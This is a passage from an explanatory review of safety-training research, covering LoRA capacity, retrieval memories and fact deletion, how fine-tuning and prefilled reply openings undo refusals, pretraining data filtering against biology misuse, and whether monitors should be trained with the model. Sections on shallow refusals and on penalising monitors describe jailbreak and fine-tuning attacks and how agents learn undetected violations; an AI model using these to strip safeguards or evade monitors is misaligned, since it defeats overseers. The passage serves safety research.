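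Kunz and Holmström's own results fit the X-MOD finding better. They tested language adapters that other researchers had trained for two finished multilingual models. With the adapter for the language of the test, one model averaged 72.6% across three tasks, the same as a version that never had language adapters. The other averaged 62.7% with the adapter and 64.9% without. Swahili was an exception for the first model, which scored 65.2% on XNLI with the Swahili adapter and 62.7% without any. Kunz and Holmström didn't test models with modules trained in from the start, so they can't say whether those would have done better.

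All these experiments concern languages, and their results may not apply equally to safety. Sixty languages compete for the same weights in nearly every sentence of the training text. Refusing to help with poisons affects far fewer sentences, so a late adapter for refusal may be closer to the RoBERTa case. An adapter for a habit that appears throughout the text, such as writing insults, may be closer to the multilingual case.

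In the comparison closest to a test of a safety module, Roland and colleagues found that LoRAs on a frozen model isolated virology about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. The frozen model had been trained on filtered data, so the adapters did not have to remove unwanted knowledge.

### How much a LoRA can learn

A late adapter may also fail because it is too small for what it has to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights. The comparison covered continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages, and instruction tuning on much smaller sets of questions and answers, which the model went through up to 16 times.

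The table shows the best results on HumanEval (code) and GSM8K (mathematics). The LoRAs have rank 256, the highest the team tried.

| Training | Different tokens available | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 20 billion | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | 14.7 billion | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Instruction tuning, code | 73 million | 49.8% | 49.7% |
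| Instruction tuning, mathematics | 103 million | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning when trained on instructions, but it fell behind in continued pretraining, and the gap grew with more data. After 20 billion tokens of code, LoRA had only about matched full fine-tuning after 4 billion. Smaller LoRAs also fell short when trained on code instructions. After four passes through the data, a rank-64 LoRA scored 41.7% and a rank-16 LoRA scored 35.8%.

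One possible reason is that a LoRA's rank is limited. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, and a LoRA of rank 16 can contain at most 16 of them. If full fine-tuning makes a change with 100 equally strong pieces, the LoRA can reproduce at most 16% of it, measured by the sum of the squared weight changes. Biderman and colleagues counted the pieces needed to account for 90% of the change that full fine-tuning made in continued pretraining on code. After 250 million tokens, the number was already 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA ranks, and it grew with more training.

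This doesn't prove that learning to code requires so many pieces. Full fine-tuning isn't designed to minimize the number of pieces, and a simpler change might work as well. The team did not repeat the count for instruction tuning, where LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

### When the adapter runs out of room

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines tried to predict when LoRA will be enough. They trained LoRAs of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They tuned the learning rate separately for each, since the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

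High-rank LoRAs learned from instruction and reasoning data as quickly as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank LoRAs kept pace at first, then continued to improve but more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind.

Matching full fine-tuning also required putting LoRAs on the feed-forward layers. LoRAs on the attention layers alone did worse than LoRAs on the feed-forward layers alone, even with the same number of weights. In some settings, using a large batch of examples for each update also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank didn't help.

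A rough calculation shows where the limit might be. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits of information per weight, and estimate that ordinary text contains about 1 bit of new information per token. A rank-256 LoRA on all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.70 billion weights, so it can hold

0.70 billion × 2 bits = 1.4 billion bits,

or about as much as 1.4 billion tokens contain. Biderman and colleagues used a slightly smaller model, but the estimate fits their results reasonably well. Their instruction sets contain far less than this and their continued pretraining far more, and in code the higher ranks pulled clearly ahead of the lower ones after about a billion tokens.

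The estimate doesn't explain every result. By the same calculation, a rank-64 LoRA can store about 350 million bits, yet it did worse than full fine-tuning on 73 million tokens of code instructions. The bit count for text is also an upper limit, because it assumes the model memorises every token, and a model can learn a general skill without doing that.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. In the simple methods that Thinking Machines used, the only training signal is a score for each complete attempt, which provides about 1 bit of information. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights, and in the experiments it learned as well as full fine-tuning.

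Most safety training uses little enough data to fit within a LoRA's capacity. Kutasov and colleagues changed Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour with 3 million tokens of conversations, and Tice and colleagues' late runs used about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents. Both are below the estimated limit for a rank-256 LoRA. Maini and colleagues' rewritten web text, at more than 100 billion tokens, is far above it. A LoRA may therefore be enough to add a particular disposition to a finished model, but probably not the effect of a whole safety pretraining run. Enough capacity doesn't guarantee that a LoRA will learn a behaviour that carries over to new situations, and the experiments with code and mathematics didn't test for that.

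LoRA generally preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning, which would mean a smaller alignment tax. After continued pretraining on code, the model with a rank-256 LoRA averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 54.5% after full fine-tuning. In mathematics the difference was negligible. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA's advantage generally holds even when both methods have learned the new task equally well, though with a high learning rate LoRA can preserve less.

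### Fitting a library to a frozen model

A memory can hold much more than an adapter because its contents don't have to fit into trained weights. In RETRO, the retrieval model from Borgeaud and colleagues, the memory is a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens of text. It works as follows:

- The database stores passages of 64 tokens, each with the 64 tokens that came next in the original document. BERT, an older language model that stays frozen, turns each passage into a vector.
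- RETRO divides the text it is working on into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT turns each chunk into a vector too, and a search finds the passages with the nearest vectors. During training, RETRO uses the two nearest.
- A small encoder processes these passages and their continuations. Added attention parts in some of the model's layers then bring the results into the hidden state.
- What the search finds for one chunk affects only the predictions after that chunk. The search skips passages from the document the model is training on, so the model can't simply look up the answer.

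RETRO stores passages with the text that followed them, so it can use the way similar texts continued. If a chunk describes the opening of a chess game, for example, the database may contain the next moves.

Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO models from scratch, then tested whether they could add the same retrieval mechanism to a finished model. They froze an ordinary transformer and trained only the encoder and the new attention parts, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the version with about 7 billion parameters. The training used about 12 billion tokens, 3% of the amount used in pretraining. The modified model soon beat the original and came close to a RETRO model trained from scratch. With retrieval switched off, it gave exactly the same predictions as the original model.

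On WikiText-103, a fairly small set of Wikipedia articles, adding retrieval to a finished model even worked better than training with it from the start. A RETRO model trained from scratch on so little text overfitted: it learned the training articles too closely and did worse on new ones. The team therefore trained an ordinary transformer on the articles and added retrieval afterwards. Retrieval reduced the transformer's perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens the model is choosing between, from 22.96 to 18.97.

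An older method called kNN-LM needs no training at all. It finds places in a database where a model was in a similar state, notes which token came next, and mixes those tokens into the model's own prediction:

probability = λ × (probability from the database) + (1 − λ) × (probability from the model).

Borgeaud and colleagues set λ, the weight on the database's prediction, to 0.118. If the model gives the right name a probability of 2% and the database gives it 90%, the mixture gives it 0.118 × 0.90 + 0.882 × 0.02, or about 12%. On the WikiText articles, kNN-LM had a perplexity of 19.54, almost as good as RETRO's. But it stores a vector for every token, which takes 15 terabytes for Wikipedia, compared with RETRO's 215 gigabytes. The retrieved text also never enters the model, so the model can't reason about it.

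RETRO shows that a late addition can come very close to matching one trained in from the start, which adapters added late to the multilingual model failed to do. The difference is probably that RETRO's frozen transformer already makes good use of text, so the new parts only have to supply more of it. Safety modules that supply information, such as a current list of restricted chemicals, resemble this case. RETRO is weaker evidence about modules meant to change what a model is inclined to do.

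### Deleting from a memory

Deleting dangerous knowledge from a model's memory may not remove it from the model's weights. Deleting a passage from RETRO's database stops the model from copying it, but the weights may also encode the passage, because Borgeaud and colleagues drew the database and the training text from the same collection. They suggest deletion as a partial remedy for leaks of private data. To guarantee that the weights hold nothing private, they point to differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model.

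Edit memories have the same weakness in a stronger form. SERAC, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores corrections beside a frozen model. A classifier decides whether a stored correction applies to a new question. If one does, a second, smaller model uses it to answer. Otherwise the frozen model answers. Deleting a correction brings back the old answer because an edit memory, like any module on a frozen model, can hide a fact but not remove it.

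For deletion to remove a fact, the weights must not learn it in the first place. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, try to arrange this during pretraining. They first mark the facts in the training text and copy them into a database as entries of the form

(entity, relation) → value.

For the entry (Geri Halliwell, famous for) → Spice Girls, the training text contains a lookup followed by the value that the database returns. The model trains on every token except those of the value, so it learns to write the lookup but is not directly trained to predict "Spice Girls". When someone uses the model, it pauses to make the lookup and continues with whatever the database returns.

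Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleting a fact from such a model's database makes the model forget it. They asked about each fact with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. In 12,228 tests with lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer about 13 times (0.11%).

With lookups on, more facts survived. The team used the database released with the model and built others to make deletion harder.

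| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, lookups on |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | About 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Facts plus similar entries with different answers | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Facts plus paraphrases with the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

Nearly all the surviving answers came from neighbouring entries. For instance, if a developer deletes the entry for the capital of the United States, another entry may still give Washington, D.C., as the seat of the "Government of United States". The search finds this entry because its wording is similar.

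The 13.6% accuracy after deletion understates how much the model retained. It answered only about a third of these questions correctly before deletion, so it kept about two-fifths of its accuracy. Raeesi and Roed conclude that how much the system forgets depends mainly on whoever manages the database.

The 0.11% is impressive, but a model that has learned to look up every fact may answer badly without a database even if its weights contain traces of the facts. The audit also kept the model fixed, so it doesn't measure how easily further training would bring the facts back.

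*Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a related design and tests it on TOFU, which compares a model after forgetting with one that never trained on the forgotten examples. Deleting entries from the external memory left no statistically significant difference between the two and preserved the model's other abilities. NPO, which trains a model further to make it forget, damaged those abilities. The test could have missed a small difference, but pretraining with an external memory seems to allow much cleaner deletion of separable facts than later training does.

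### Memory inside the weights

The same idea can work without a database if part of the network acts as the memory. The NULLs design stores each Wikipedia article's own facts in a random selection of "sink" neurons. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) describes an earlier version, meant to isolate text that a model memorises because it appears many times in the training data. Each repeated text activates the same sinks every time, so those sinks learn its exact wording while the shared neurons learn what it has in common with other texts.

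An ordinary model predicted the repeated texts almost perfectly. With the sinks removed, the new model predicted those texts much less well but still generalised well at a billion parameters. The design reduced general ability more in smaller models.

The method in *Memorization Sinks* requires every copy of a text to have the same identifier, because the identifier determines which sinks switch on. When half of the identifiers were scrambled, the sinks isolated the text much less effectively.

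Dangerous knowledge would probably cause the same problem, because different authors describe a laboratory method in different words. Each description would have its own identifier and sinks, and the shared neurons would learn whatever the descriptions have in common. Paraphrases cause a similar failure in Raeesi and Roed's databases. In both designs, a developer has to find every version of a piece of knowledge to delete it, much as when filtering pretraining data.

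These memories also suit some safety aims better than others. A database can easily store the name of a toxin's precursor, but it can't easily store the knowledge of how to fix a failed experiment, because that depends on general reasoning that stays in the weights. Dispositions are even harder to store. A database can record that a chemical is restricted, but the tendency to refuse a request for it has to come from the model's training or from a module that acts on its output.

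## Whether installed safety survives further training

Further training can remove a disposition that came from earlier training. An assistant goes through several more stages of training after pretraining, companies fine-tune it for their own tasks, and anyone who downloads its weights can train it on whatever they like.

Supporters of early training expect a model to retain what it learns first, because every later stage uses far less data. Critics accept that pretraining can make good or bad conduct somewhat easier to bring out, but they think post-training affects behaviour so much more strongly that it determines which appears. Pretraining experiments have given both sides some support. Tice et al. and Sam et al. could still measure the effect of safety data after later training, while OpenAI found that reasoning training left little difference between models midtrained on data about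 good AIs and those midtrained on data about bad ones.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

By 2024, several teams had shown that a little fine-tuning could strip an assistant of its safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happened because safety training at the time mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply and left the rest much as pretraining had made it.

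Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant from Meta, began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of 330 harmful requests. Researchers then tested the base model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time when it wrote the whole reply itself, but only 2.1% of the time when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could get good results by changing only the opening words.

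Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to learn to refuse after the opening of a reply. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once the model's replies nearly always open with a refusal, it rarely receives a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

The probability of a harmful reply h is a product:

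P(h | request) = P(first token of h | request) × P(rest of h | request, first token).

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model starts a harmful reply from 0.5 to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it finishes the reply once started at 0.8. The probability of the whole harmful reply falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, and the model looks safe. But someone who can supply the first token will still get the rest 80% of the time. When Qi and colleagues started Llama's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42%, and with 40 tokens it was 57%.

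Fine-tuning can quickly undo a safety change to the opening of a model's replies. Training the model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the reply.

Harmless data sometimes did damage too:

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
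|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% |

Fine-tuning on harmful examples broke the safety of both Llama and Google's Gemma. Benign fine-tuning also damaged Llama's safety but hardly affected Gemma's, so that damage doesn't happen to every assistant.

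The first of two remedies Qi and colleagues tried was to train Llama on 256 artificial examples, many of which begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal. The attack with 40 supplied tokens then worked 4.5% of the time instead of 57%. The model also stayed safer after benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still make it unsafe.

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself by penalising large shifts in the first five tokens. With this penalty, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama's attack success rate to only 4.6%. Fine-tuning on the conversation summaries raised it to 3.2%, and the model's summaries were almost as good as without the penalty. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could use this method, but it offers no protection once the weights are public, because an attacker would leave the penalty out.

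Later work suggests that post-training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference tuning with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, staging raised average suppression from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the subjects used in training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

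A model's activations can still contain the information that a reply is harmful even when the model continues it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The longer the reply had run, the more clearly the hidden state at that marker separated harmful replies from harmless ones. The last generated word gave a much weaker signal. So the shallow part of the model's safety may be the link between recognising harm and acting on that recognition, which an attached probe could help to strengthen.

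### Drift back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general reason why safety training does not last. They argue that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when they are trained further, which they call elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses all its training data. When new data disturb the model, it loses the least on the largest dataset. For each dataset i,

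(size of dataset i) × (change in how well the model fits it) ≈ the same constant.

Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and post-training to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. A pull stretches the weak spring, post-training, further. In their formula, the change in a model's fit to each dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. Olmo 3's pretraining data was about 130 times as large as its post-training data, so a disturbance that worsened its fit to the pretraining data by 0.001 would worsen its fit to the post-training data by about 0.13.

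However, the theory does not account for the order of training, because it treats all the data as one collection that the model compresses together. The disagreement about early and late safety is largely about that order. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is that it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data.

They tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained each saved version on text written by the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. They take this as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier versions may also have written more predictable text, which would lower the loss even if the model had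 no tendency to return to its pretrained state.

In the second test, the team trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but a small number of unsafe examples made them deteriorate faster, and they ended up less safe than the others. Their higher starting score could explain the faster decline but not the lower final score. The drop was also sharper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round used deliberately unsafe replies, so the models may have become unsafe by learning from those replies rather than by returning to their pretrained behavior.

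*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the theory to individual fine-tuning examples. Examples produce the largest gradients when their answers differ most from what the aligned model would write, and the paper identifies these examples as the most likely to trigger the drift.

If models do drift back, what they drift towards depends on what pretraining contained. Elasticity is then an argument for early safety data, since a model that learned good conduct in pretraining would drift towards it. Tice and colleagues report such a pattern, in which benign fine-tuning wore away the effects of post-training and their models moved back towards the rates of misalignment they had after midtraining.

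### Knowledge that was never there

The best evidence that an early intervention can last comes from removing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to publish model weights without giving people help with biological weapons. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion of midtraining, after filtering the text in up to two stages:

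- A program searches each document for technical terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining set, go straight into the training data.
- A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones are really about the dangerous subjects.

Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. Scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

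The team measured what the models knew using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

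They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the biology documents that had supplied the blocklist. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains LoRAs on a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous text. Before any further training, it suppressed the dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles that contained no dangerous biology quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

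The attack on the filtered models took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Roland and colleagues' experiments are less reassuring, because an adapter brought virology into a filtered model with 40 million tokens. But they measured how well the model predicted virology papers, and a model may get better at that long before it can answer difficult questions.

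Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, so the two methods covered different weaknesses. None of the defenses the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Because filtered models can use supplied text, a company that runs its own model could let only trusted users search a restricted library.

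The team rewrote the dangerous biology documents to include errors and added them to midtraining, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the false documents often raised its score, perhaps because the documents still made it more familiar with the subject.

None of these models had instruction training, and they were weaker than other open models of their size. The experiments can't show how long ignorance would last in a model that can infer some of the missing facts.

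### A motive that 164 examples overturned

Baines and colleagues tested whether something added to a model lasts as well as something kept out of it. In their trading game, models assign crews either by a charter or for profit. Midtraining on the charter updated all the weights and used 190 million tokens (47.5 million seen four times), plus an equal amount of ordinary text. After instruction training, the models learned the job from 8,192 examples.

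Replacing 164 of these examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut the largest model's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13% in cases where the charter and profit conflicted. The remaining examples were consistent with both motives.

| Midtraining | Charter followed, no conflicting examples | Charter followed, 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |
| 190 million tokens about the charter | 90% | 13% |
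| 1 billion tokens about the charter | 89% | 17% |

Five times as much midtraining added only four percentage points. The conflicting examples outweighed the midtraining and also reduced its effect. Without them, the model midtrained on the charter chose the charter's crew over the cheapest one 90 to 7, while the model midtrained on unrelated text split 37 to 55. The first model's odds of choosing the charter's crew were about 19 times as high as the second's. With the conflicting examples, the splits were 13 to 82 and 5 to 92, and the ratio between the odds fell to about 3. Under Bayes' rule, the same new evidence would have changed both models' odds by the same factor, leaving the ratio at 19.

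Midtraining on profit held up better. In that model, 164 examples favouring the charter reduced choices of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal too, but the model still chose the charter's crew less often than the cheapest one, 38% of the time. After the same examples, a model midtrained on unrelated text chose the charter's crew 77% of the time. The charter midtraining may have been easier to undo because the shipping charter was invented, whereas profit is a familiar motive in ordinary text.

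In the later stage, Baines and colleagues taught the job with a LoRA, which left the model's own weights unchanged. In the largest model, the LoRA had rank 64 and was applied only to the attention layers. A small adapter therefore overrode the effect of earlier training that could change every weight. This should worry a developer who expects midtraining to protect a model after customers fine-tune it, since LoRA is a common and inexpensive way to fine-tune.

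These results don't show that the adapter erased the charter, however. Before it learned the job, the midtrained model followed the charter in only 33% of the conflicts and gave an unreadable answer in another 26%. The adapter left the midtrained weights in place, but it taught the model a new task and, in doing so, determined which motive the task would bring out. The team used only LoRA at this stage, so the results also can't show whether full fine-tuning would have overridden more or less.

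The difference between the models trained with and without the conflicting examples showed only in their choice of crews. The two groups knew the charter's rules about equally well, recited them in similar detail, and expressed much the same preference for rules over profit. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model by asking about its values could therefore miss a change in its conduct.

### Rules that fine-tuning never showed

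Midtraining is also supposed to cover situations that later fine-tuning examples leave out. This time all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, but the team used only examples in which five of the charter's seven rules determined the choice of crew. One of the other two rules disqualifies crews that have already completed three runs that week.

The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, regardless of their midtraining. On the two rules that weren't demonstrated, midtraining raised the largest model's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The first gain is substantial, but the largest model still chose wrongly nearly half the time, which is too often for a reliable safeguard.

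Some of the gain came from worked examples in the midtraining documents, in which a dispatcher applies a rule to particular crews. In a separate test with a 12-billion-parameter model, midtraining raised charter-following from 22% to 65% when the documents included worked examples, but only to 37% when they just described the practice. This makes it less likely that a developer can explain a principle and rely on the model to work out how to act on it.

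In a second invented setting, models were given text about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with rules such as writing AND in capitals. They were then trained on programs that used four of its rules but never the other four. After 1,024 examples, use of the four missing rules had fallen from 75% to 50% in the largest model and from 48% to 9% in the smallest. The models may have learned from the absence, since a rule's absence from a thousand programs is evidence that it isn't a rule.

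Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of midtraining on the dispatchers. Without written reasoning, the model midtrained on the charter followed it only about 8 percentage points more often than the comparison model. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was 34 points according to the paper's text and 20 according to its table of results. When the models could reason first, the one midtrained on the charter sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. In the Python 4 setting, however, reinforcement learning increased the use of the missing rules, though only to about 20%.

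Baines and colleagues also repeated a test of Anthropic's model spec midtraining. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on conversations that followed the spec, then measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios where it acted as an agent. When 2% of those conversations contradicted the spec, the rate rose from 6% to 31% in the midtrained model. Without midtraining, it was 65%. When 20% of the conversations contradicted the spec, the midtrained model reached 67%, about the same as a model with only instruction training. Midtraining gave limited protection, but it held up much better against a few bad examples than it did in the trading game.

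The trading game is simple, most of the results come from a single training run, and the experiments cover only a few families of models. Baines and colleagues based their methods on what companies have published, and they expect the leading laboratories to have better ones. Their results are good evidence that midtraining can be fragile, but they can't show how fragile it is in a commercial model.

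### Why missing facts outlast motives

Undoing the intervention in *Deep Ignorance* takes far more information than undoing the one in the trading game, so their seemingly opposite results need not conflict. To restore the missing biology, an attacker has to teach the model thousands of separate facts. A dispatcher trained on text about the charter can already follow it or find the cheapest crew. Further training only has to establish which of the two it does, and 164 examples are plenty for that.

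O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. They found that Maini and colleagues' filtered models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones.

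For a developer who publishes weights, this makes missing knowledge a more dependable safeguard than a motive, at least until someone supplies the information. A motive needs protection at every later stage of training, which the developer can provide only while it controls that training. Even then, 2% of a set of several thousand examples could easily reward the wrong thing, so the developer would have to check the examples closely and retest the model's conduct after each round.

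## Whether a monitor should be trained together with the model it watches

A monitor can do some of that retesting while the model is in use, by checking the model's activations or written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Developers disagree about whether to train the two together. Supporters expect joint training to make harm easier to detect in the model's activations. Critics reply that a monitor is an independent check only if the model hasn't been trained on its verdicts, because a model trained on them may learn to satisfy the monitor instead of behaving well.

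Both sides have a point, since "training together" can mean several arrangements, and some of them have opposite effects.

### Four couplings

The arrangements differ in what the monitor contributes to the model's training. In the table, a head is a small output layer that reads the model's hidden state, much like a probe.

| Coupling | What the monitor reads | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
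| Frozen probe | A finished model | Nothing |
| Blocked head | A model still in training | Nothing, because the head's gradient stops before it reaches the model |
| Shaping head | A model still in training | To make the head's answers more accurate |
| Penalising monitor | A model still in training | To get fewer bad verdicts |

When Alain and Bengio's classifiers ran during training, they were blocked heads, meaning that what they learned did not change the model. The harmfulness tags used by Maini and colleagues act as a shaping head, because learning to predict them changes the whole model.

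The same probe can move from one row to another. While its scores are only logged, it is a frozen probe. If someone subtracts those scores from the model's reward in later training, it becomes a penalising monitor, even though its own weights haven't changed. In reinforcement learning, the gradient doesn't need to pass through the monitor, because the scores affect the model by lowering its reward.

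### Raising or lowering the same score

Suppose a model cheats on a task, and let p be the monitor's score for that attempt, from 0 (honest) to 1 (cheating). Training on the task alone would leave p at 0.2, and moving it to another value adds (p − 0.2)² to the task loss. A shaping head adds its own squared error. The right answer is 1, so the total is

(p − 0.2)² + (1 − p)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The head has made the cheating easier to detect. A penalising monitor adds the score itself:

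(p − 0.2)² + p.

This total is lowest at p = 0, where the monitor no longer detects the cheating.

A penalty can also make the model cheat less, which is why a developer would use one. If the model cheats in a share c of its attempts and the monitor gives those attempts an average score of p, the average penalty is c × p. With c = 0.4 and p = 0.5, that is 0.2. The model could cut this to 0.1 by cheating half as often, or by cheating just as often in ways that the monitor scores half as high. What it learns depends on which change is easier and on how much it gains by cheating.

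In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses the incentives of AI agents that earn rewards for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Suppose a violation earns an agent 10 extra points, and the agent loses 50 if caught. Violations raise its average reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10 / 50, or 20%. If the chance is 30%, the agent earns more by following the rules. But if the agent also gets better at avoiding the monitor and the chance falls to 10%, each violation gains 10 − 5 = 5 points on average, and further training encourages more of them.

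Baum therefore warns that more training can make an agent less safe. A better monitor helps, but the agent can learn to evade that one too. Separate alignment training may not solve the problem either, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one. The analysis identifies which behaviour earns the most reward, but training doesn't always find that behaviour.

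A shaping head avoids this incentive, particularly in pretraining, where other people wrote the text, so the model can't change whether it is harmful. But if the labels miss a kind of harm, the head learns to miss it too.

### A value head trained from the first token

Korbak and colleagues trained a shaping head as part of advantage-weighted regression, one of the methods they compared with conditional training. Their value head is a single linear layer that shares all the model's other layers. At each token, it predicts the reward R of the sentence that contains the token. For each token, the model and the head together maximise

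α × log π(token) × exp((R − V) / β) − (1 − α) × (V − R)²,

where π(token) is the probability the model gives the token and V is the head's prediction. The first part trains the model to write, giving more weight to text that is better than the head predicted. The second part trains the head, and its gradient also changes the layers they share. The constant α divides the weight between the two parts, and β sets how strongly the reward matters.

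This method reduced toxicity only slightly, but the weighting can explain that even if the value head had no fault. For toxicity, the team set β to 1, and the reward R was between −1 and 0. If the head predicts −0.1, a harmless sentence with a reward of 0 gets a weight of e^0.1, or 1.11, and a toxic one with a reward of −0.9 gets e^−0.8, or 0.45. The model therefore still learns to imitate the toxic sentence, with about 40% of the harmless sentence's weight. Reward-weighted regression, which has no value head, performed about as poorly.

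A more accurate head would weaken the method further. Once the head can tell from the opening words that a sentence is toxic, V is close to R, and the weight returns to e^0 = 1. The model then learns the rest of the sentence as it would in standard pretraining. A model could therefore contain an excellent monitor and still write insults. The toxicity scores measure the model's text, so they are weak evidence of how well such a head would work as a monitor.

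The results on code suggest that a value head doesn't have to reduce capability much. For code, the team set α to 0.05, which gave the head's error 95% of the weight, and the model still did at least as well on HumanEval as one trained with conditional training. But the rewards for code were violations per character, so the squared errors were probably tiny, and the head may have affected the shared layers much less than you would expect from a 95% weight.

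### Models with built-in concept layers

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, makes a monitor part of the model's main computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, which has a layer of named concepts between the transformer and the final output. Unlike most language models, it writes by filling in masked tokens. An automatic annotator labelled over a trillion tokens of text using more than 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to represent these concepts while it learned to write.

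Each concept k has a direction v_k and a strength c_k. For a token with output weights w, the score is a sum:

score(token) = c₁(w · v₁) + c₂(w · v₂) + … + the part not explained by named concepts.

Suppose the concept "poisons" has a strength of 0.5 and its direction has a dot product of 4 with the weights for "arsenic". The concept then adds 2 to the score of "arsenic", and setting its strength to zero lowers that score by exactly 2.

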